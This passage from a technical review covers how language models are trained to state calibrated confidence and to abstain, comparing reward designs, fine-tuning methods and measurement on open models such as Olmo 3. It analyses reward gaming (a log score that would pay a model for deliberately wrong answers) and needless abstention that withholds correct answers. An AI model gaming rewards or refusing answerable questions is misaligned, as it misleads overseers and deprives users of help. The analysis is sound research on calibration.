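If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is 2pq − q². This is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, so the model does best by stating its confidence accurately. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

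The second property depends on the scoring rule. A logarithmic score also favors honest confidence, but it turns the expected reward into

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is negative for any p from just above 0 to about 65%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns exactly zero. A model with a 60% chance of solving a problem would therefore earn more by writing nonsense and saying so. A reward for calibration alone has a similar flaw, because a model can always be perfectly calibrated about an answer it knows to be wrong.

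The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B on HotpotQA questions, each with a set of paragraphs from which they had sometimes removed the relevant ones. They then tested it on those questions and on six other datasets:

| | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
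| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training with the correctness reward, the model's stated confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all. But the average probability it gave to the tokens of its answer did, with an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA. Training hadn't erased the signal, at least on these questions, but the model didn't express it when asked for a number. Asking the same model to reason about its uncertainty first barely helped, lowering the ECE from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of RLCR's improvement came from the reward.

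After RLCR training, the model's calibration error on unfamiliar datasets was still 0.21, and it sometimes had high confidence in several answers that couldn't all be right. RLCR also doesn't teach the model to abstain. Since the expected reward, p², is never below zero, the model always does at least as well by answering and reporting a low confidence as by abstaining. A developer still has to set a threshold and replace the answers that fall below it with "I don't know", but can choose a different threshold for each use. The three-level reward in TruthRL builds one threshold into the model.

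### When confidence sticks at a few values

A confidence reward, like a penalty for wrong answers, can only reinforce what the model already produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sampled responses from Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E2B and Olmo 3 7B before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, even though many of the answers were wrong.

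The researchers prove that this slows learning. For each confidence value i that a model might state, the strength of the update is

πᵢ × (uᵢ − J),

where πᵢ is the probability of stating that value, uᵢ is its expected reward, and J is the average reward over all values. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states either 95% or 30%. If it states 30% half of the time, the update in favor of that value is 0.106. If it states 30% only once in a hundred times, the update is 0.004, about 25 times weaker, although 30% is the correct value. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with RLCR, its calibration error fell during training but its AUROC didn't rise. It had shifted between a few high values until their average was closer to its accuracy.

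*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in a method that asks the model for its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates its chance of solving the problem, and the target is the share of the group's responses that are right. After answering, it estimates the chance that its answer is right, and the target is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. The first estimate has the same target for every response in a group, so if all eight responses state 90%, they all earn the same reward for it. Subtracting the average then reduces that reward to zero, and differences in the other rewards dominate training. In early runs, the first estimate collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered.

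Finlay and colleagues avoided this by first training on the early estimate alone, for 400 of 500 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model and for 100 steps with a 30-billion-parameter one. On mathematics problems, the smaller model's final confidence had an ECE of 0.028 with CALIBER and 0.092 with RLCR in the same setup. Its AUROC was also higher with CALIBER (0.806 against 0.753). With the larger model, the methods were nearly equal. Both methods still failed on SimpleQA, where the smaller model got only 5% of the questions right and had a calibration error of 0.30 with CALIBER and 0.55 with RLCR.

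Another method in the same comparison had models state their confidence only before reasoning. On mathematics, the larger model trained this way was very well calibrated (ECE 0.023), but its confidence barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.508). Like the models described earlier with this combination, it stated nearly the same confidence for every problem.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times. CalibSFT replaces the confidence stated in each response with the average of two numbers: the model's success rate on the question, and 1 if the response was right or 0 if it was wrong. If the model succeeds 40% of the time, its right responses get a confidence of 70% and its wrong ones 20%. The training set contains equal numbers of responses for each confidence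 value, so the model gets practice at stating low ones. It learns the confidence from all the responses but the reasoning only from the correct ones, so it doesn't learn to imitate its own mistakes.

The table gives results for Qwen3 8B, which was trained on mathematics. The other eight benchmarks are mostly factual and reading questions.

| | Mathematics: ECE | AUROC | Other benchmarks: ECE | AUROC |
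|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| RLCR alone | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

CalibSFT improved calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods that Wang and colleagues tried, with no loss of accuracy. On its own, it nearly halved the calibration error on benchmarks outside mathematics but lowered the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61, so the model sounded less overconfident but became worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Even combined with RLCR, it reached an AUROC of only 0.71 on those benchmarks, too low to remove most errors without also withholding many correct answers.

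## What open developers can do

A small team can't run every method described so far and doesn't need to. Measurement should come first, because it takes far fewer resources than training and shows what kind of training the model needs, if any.

### An order of work

| Step | What it needs | What is scarce outside large laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Measure what the base model knows | Questions with known answers, the model's attempts at them, a grader | Labeled questions from the field where people will use the model |
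| 2. Audit the fine-tuning data | A sample of claims, and the base model's answers to questions about them | Reliable extraction and checking of claims in long responses |
| 3. Choose or adapt the teacher | The student's own attempts at the teacher's prompts | Teachers that abstain well and know about as much as the student |
| 4. Set the reward | A penalty for wrong answers, and a starting model that sometimes abstains | Computing power for sampling responses |
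| 5. Check for needless abstention | A second test run in which the model must answer | Unanswerable questions with close answerable counterparts |

Open developers can take the first step with public trivia datasets. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, put 3,000 questions from one of them, TriviaQA, to Olmo 3 7B and got 2,540 usable answers, 53% of them right. Moon, an independent researcher, trained models with software for Apple's processors, so this work doesn't require a data center. Open models can also grade the answers. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters agreed with hand-checked labels on 97% of 240 random replies, compared with 84% for a text-matching rule. Labeled questions in medicine or law are harder to get, because an expert has to write or check them.

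The audit can use a random sample of claims. Becker and colleagues wrote five questions per claim and asked each twice, so checking 500 claims their way would take 5,000 short answers from the base model. If the model didn't know 20% of those claims, the share it didn't know among all the claims would probably be within about four percentage points of 20%. Few teams could find every such claim in two million responses, but many could add a few thousand "I don't know" responses to questions the base model has failed.

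To choose a teacher, the team can give the student a sample of the teacher's prompts and count the factual questions that only the teacher gets right. If there are many, it is safer to use the teacher for training on tasks where the prompt contains the needed information, such as answering questions about a passage, than on recalling facts from memory.

A teacher's responses can also be more useful in comparisons than as examples to imitate. Ettinger and colleagues found that further supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on responses from Qwen3 32B lowered a 7B Olmo model's average score on ten tests from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas preference training (DPO) that favored those responses over ones from Qwen3 0.6B raised it to 72.9. The Olmo team didn't test this method for abstention, but developers could build similar pairs for it, favoring "I don't know" over the student's own wrong guess and a right answer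 over a needless "I don't know".

Computing power is scarcest at the fourth step because the model must write many responses for each update. For Olmo 3's 7B reasoning model, writing the responses took about 14 times as much computing as updating the parameters. One pass through the training prompts initially took 14 days on nine servers, and better software cut that to seven days on five. Cost is also the most common complaint among developers who work with open models. In a Mozilla survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named computing or infrastructure costs as a challenge, and 18% named the difficulty of evaluating or comparing models.

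Penalizing wrong answers adds almost nothing to the cost of training, but it changes which questions are useful for training. The Olmo team dropped any group of responses that all earned the same reward. If correct answers earn 1 and all other responses earn 0, this removes every group that contains both wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answers. With a penalty, wrong answers earn less than abstentions, so such a group stays in and can teach the model to abstain.

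The team also removed prompts that the 7B model already solved more than 62.5% of the time. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a model gains on average by answering whenever its chance of success is above 50%, so this filter would remove most of the questions it should practice answering. A team that adds a penalty should keep some easy questions.

The last step is to run the test again with an instruction never to abstain, to check whether the model has become too cautious. Moon did this after adding a prompt line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain". With a stated confidence threshold of 75%, the line raised average abstention across 12 open checkpoints from 20% to 91%. With a threshold of 50%, Olmo 3 7B declined 483 of 500 questions, but it got 32% of those right when it had to answer, so it had withheld about 155 right answers. Kirichenko and colleagues also increased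 abstention with a carefully written system prompt. Prompts are the easiest remedy to try, but they need this check as much as training does.

### What the open recipes contain

Fully open recipes let outsiders check whether the training data includes examples of abstention, instead of inferring this from the model's behavior. Olmo 3 is still the main example from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), since Olmo-core 3, released in October 2026, is training software and the Olmicro models, released in November, are base models. Ai2's newest related release is XYBench, listed in its *Latest research*, which uses 8,115 questions to test whether a model notices a misconception in a user's request.

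Olmo 3's training data includes prompts that call for abstention, but the recipe lists them under safety. They come from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model shouldn't simply fulfill. Some of its questions have no known answer, contain a false premise or leave out a necessary detail. CoCoNot supplied 10,227 of the 2.27 million SFT prompts for the 7B reasoning model and 927 of the 200,000 prompts for preference training, slightly under 0.5% of each set. DeepSeek R1 wrote the SFT responses. None of these examples is matched to what Olmo itself knows. The data for the version without reasoning also includes simulated tool use in which the assistant declines because it lacks information or a suitable tool.

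The rewards give no explicit credit for abstaining. In mathematics, any response that doesn't match the reference answer earns 0. For chat, a judge model gives a score between 0 and 1, sometimes by comparing the response with a reference. The Olmo team also removed some chat prompts on which another model's answers rarely matched the reference. This removes bad data, but also hard questions on which a model could have learned to abstain.

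PopQA, the main test of factual memory, has the same gap. It counts how often the right answer appears in the response, so an abstention scores no better than an error. Olmo 3 7B Instruct scored 16.5 after SFT, 20.7 after preference training and 14.1 after reinforcement learning. From the score alone, the drop could mean that the model lost knowledge, abstained more or both.

Moon tested the published checkpoints of four open recipes on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, and prompted the models to abstain if their probability of being right was below 75%. The numbers of wrong answers in the table are calculated from Moon's abstention rates and scores.

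| Per 100 questions | Declined after SFT | After preference training | Final model | Wrong after SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 48 | 70 | 70 | 33 | 15 | 13 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5 | 6 | 5 | 38 | 34 | 36 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3 | 3 | 5 | 47 | 44 | 44 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 7 | 12 | 10 | 50 | 46 | 45 |

Preference training more than halved Olmo 3's wrong answers, while its right answers fell only from about 19 to 16 per 100. The same stage hardly changed abstention in Tülu 3 or OLMo 2, which share nearly the same recipe. In the biography test described earlier, Olmo 3 also became much more cautious after preference training. Its preferred responses came from a strong model and its rejected responses from a weak one, which may explain the change if the strong model abstained more often. The preference data is public, so anyone can count the abstentions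 in each set of responses.

The internal signal doesn't explain the differences between recipes. When asked whether its own answer was correct, the final Olmo 3 separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.81. SmolLM3 scored 0.83 but declined only 10% of questions.

The signal also remained after post-training. Preference training raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by about nine points on average, but after Moon rescaled the confidence, the AUROC was almost the same as before preference training. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that classifiers trained on Olmo 3's activations made fewer errors on a truth-detection task after post-training. For the 7B model, their error rate had already fallen from 0.286 early in pretraining to 0.111 in the finished base model.

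Researchers could also try to find out why OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B* is very cautious. OpenBMB has published the model's SFT data, which researchers could search for abstentions, as well as the SFT checkpoint mentioned earlier. It also lists TriviaQA and NQ-Open among the sources for reinforcement learning.

### Setting the threshold outside the model

The open models that Moon tested didn't follow a confidence threshold stated in the prompt. With "I abstain" as a named option, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 points.

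Training helped only partly. Moon fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 2,276 trivia questions with thresholds of 50% and 90%. At 50%, the model answered 31% of the test questions. At 30%, a level it hadn't trained on, it should have answered more but answered only 17%. A version trained on four thresholds did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose. But in both versions, a request to keep replies to a few words undid the training. At 75%, the first version answered 1% of questions without that request and more than 93% with it.

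A simple program can apply the threshold more reliably. The model always answers and then estimates the probability that its answer is correct. The program calibrates this estimate using labeled questions and shows the answer only if the calibrated probability is above the threshold.

At a threshold of 75%, where a wrong answer loses three points, Olmo 3 lost 0.887 points per question without the conversion. With 100 labeled questions it lost 0.042, with 200 it gained 0.023, and with all 2,540 it gained 0.036. A few hundred labels provided most of the benefit, although the gain over declining every question was small.

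Those labels have to come from questions like the ones the model will face. When Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the 12 checkpoints answered 29% of questions at the 75% threshold. On average, they would have scored better by declining every question.

### The base model as a calibrator

The base model can replace some of these labels, because it is usually better calibrated than the model built from it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, call their method disagreement-aware confidence alignment, or DACA. It is a form of temperature scaling. The usual way to choose the scaling constant, τ, requires correct answers. DACA instead chooses the τ that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's, by minimizing

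Σ D(p ‖ softmax(g/τ)),

where p is the base model's distribution over the possible answers, g is the tuned model's scores, softmax turns scores into probabilities, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The sum covers only questions on which the two models prefer the same answer.

Suppose a question has two options. The tuned model gives A a probability of 98%, and the base model gives it 70%. A temperature τ of about 4.6 lowers the 98% to 70%. Now suppose the base model instead gives B 70%. No temperature can make the tuned model prefer B, so the closest match is an infinite τ, which gives each option 50%. If many such questions stayed in the sum, they would push τ too high and make the tuned model underconfident. The base model's confidence in these cases also indicates how likely B is to be right, not A.

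On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, DACA reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) about as much as temperature scaling with labels:

| ECE on MMLU | Before | DACA, without labels | Temperature scaling, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 16.4% | 8.4% | 8.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.7% | 8.6% | 9.7% |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 16.2% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 12.9% | 7.8% | 8.4% |

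The labeled method had only a small set of questions for each subject, which probably held it back.

DACA also worked on Ai2's post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. On medical exam questions, it cut the ECE from 14.9% to 4.6% for the SFT version, from 25.1% to 5.4% for the version after preference training, and from 25.2% to 6.0% for the version after reinforcement learning. The errors before DACA was applied suggest that preference training caused much of the miscalibration in this recipe and reinforcement learning almost none. For questions without listed options, DACA adjusts the model's confidence that its own answer is correct. On one such test, this reduced the ECE of Qwen 2.5 32B from 31.0% to 5.2%.

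The base model can come from a different family than the model being calibrated. Google's open Gemma 3 12B base model reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of GPT-4o, a closed model, from 21.2% to 7.0%. Developers of closed models and their customers can therefore benefit from open base models.

Like other kinds of rescaling, DACA makes a confidence threshold correspond roughly to actual accuracy but does little to improve a poor ranking of answers. The paper reports that answers above each confidence threshold are more accurate after calibration. Part of that gain is expected, because a less overconfident model has fewer answers above the threshold. The method depends on the base model being well calibrated on the questions in use. Its main practical advantage is that a team can refit τ for each new field using unlabeled questions. This might avoid the failure Moon found between TriviaQA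 and PopQA, but the two methods haven't been compared directly.

### Does search make recall unimportant?

A developer could object that a small model doesn't need to know the limits of its memory if it can look things up. Results for Olmo 3 7B Instruct partly support this. The model scored 14% on PopQA from memory and 79% on a sample of SimpleQA questions with search tools. The questions differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that search helps.

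To search only when needed, a model still has to detect which questions it can't answer correctly on its own. It could instead search every time, but that would cost more. Even then, it would have to detect when the results don't answer the question, and some facts, such as the weight of a vet client's dog, can't be found by searching.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, both without search and with up to ten Wikipedia searches per question. With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions on which the models abstained fell from about 54% to 48%. The average number of tokens per correct response, with an amount added for each search, doubled.

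One small model, Hermes3 3B, accounts for more than half of the fall in abstention. Its abstention rate fell from 61% to 28%, while the average for the other eight fell only from about 53% to 50%. The evidence that search badly damages abstention is therefore weaker than it looks from the overall average. But search didn't fix the problem. On questions with missing information, the models abstained only 28% of the time without search and 22% with it.

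Allowing more searches didn't help either. OpenAI's o4-mini stopped gaining accuracy after about seven searches, but kept abstaining less often as the search limit rose. Abstention did improve when the search results contained evidence that a question had no answer.

### Measuring error against coverage

Developers can get a better test than a single abstention rate by having the model answer every question, sorting the answers by confidence, and calculating the error rate for the most confident 10%, 20%, and so on up to 100%. Plotting error against coverage, the share of questions answered, shows the error rate and coverage they would get at every possible confidence threshold.

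Two limits help in reading the curve. If a model gets a share A of all questions right and its confidence is no better than chance, its error rate is 1 − A at every coverage. If its confidence separates right from wrong perfectly, it makes no errors until coverage reaches A, after which the error rate is 1 − A/coverage. Moon's external threshold provides a few points between these limits, averaged over 12 checkpoints on 500 questions:

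| Share of questions answered | Error rate among the answers |
|---|---|
| 100% | 53% |
| 46% | 29% |
| 17% | 18% |
| 4% | 11% |

With perfect confidence, the average model could have answered 46% of the questions with hardly any errors.

The prompt line that offered "I abstain" led the same models to answer 7% to 9% of questions, with error rates of 16% to 19%. When Moon used the models' confidence to choose the same number of questions, accuracy wasn't clearly different. So the line seems to have made the models answer fewer questions without making them better at choosing which ones to answer.

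Comparisons between models should also hold accuracy roughly equal. A more accurate model makes fewer errors whatever share of questions it answers, even if its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. Checkpoints from one recipe often differ little in accuracy, so they are well suited to this test. Developers can compare models with different accuracies by measuring how far each model's curve falls short of the one it would have if its confidence ranked every right answer above every wrong one.

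Developers should plot questions nobody can answer separately, since every direct answer to them is an error. A useful plot compares how often a model answers these questions with how often it declines similar answerable ones. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues built sets that pair the two kinds. For example, one question asks for the capital of Georgia, which could be a country or an American state, and its counterpart specifies the country. Developers should also report separate results for questions with unknown answers, false premises and missing details.

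The test should also state the abstention rule in several wordings. At a threshold of 75%, the average abstention rate in Moon's experiments ranged from 9% to 35% depending on the wording. A sentence that invited the models to say "I don't know", without giving a threshold, produced an average rate of 55%. Real progress would be a lower error rate at the same coverage and accuracy, with similar results for each wording.

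### The missing experiment

Comparing published checkpoints can't fully separate the effects of training data, teachers and rewards, because recipes usually differ in several of these at once. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists two useful exceptions to the usual order of training. One version of Olmo 3 was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, with no SFT. Apertus 1.5 8B, another fully open model, was trained with reinforcement learning before preference training. Comparisons with these models can suggest explanations, but a controlled experiment would start from one base model and change one ingredient at a time.

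Olmo 3 7B would be a good choice, since its pretraining data is public and a larger model from the same family could serve as a teacher. The experiment would have three stages, each with two versions:

| Stage | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| SFT data | No abstentions | Abstentions on questions the base model fails |
| Teacher for on-policy distillation | A model made from the same 7B base | A model made from Olmo 3 32B |
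| Reward | 1 for a right answer, 0 for anything else | 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, −1 for a wrong answer |

The prompts and the amount of training would stay the same. Both teachers would learn to abstain at the same confidence threshold, so that they differ mainly in knowledge. The eight combinations, with three random seeds each, would give 24 finished models. An extra SFT dataset with the same number of abstentions, placed at random, would show whether their placement matters or only their number.

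Testing every model after each training stage would help separate the explanations. If pretraining is the main limit, the error–coverage curves should stay close together in all eight combinations. If the SFT examples matter most, a gap should open at the first stage and persist through the later ones. If a mismatch with the teacher is harmful, distillation from the 32B model should lead to more wrong answers, mostly on questions that only that teacher can answer. If correctness rewards cause the problem, abstention should fall in the last stage under the first reward but not the second. The causes may also interact; for example, the penalty may work only in models whose SFT data included abstentions.

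The experiment would take much less compute than training 24 reasoning models. Olmo 3's reasoning responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens during reinforcement learning, whereas Moon allowed at most 256 tokens for a short factual answer. A team could also run a pilot that uses a smaller base model or trains only a small set of added parameters.

Researchers would have to define abstention in advance and check a sample of replies from every training stage by hand, because the measured abstention rate can depend heavily on the grading method. For the version of Olmo 3 trained without SFT, Moon's model grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a rule that looked for an abstaining phrase in the first sentence counted 1%. A difference that large could hide the effect of a training stage or be mistaken for one.
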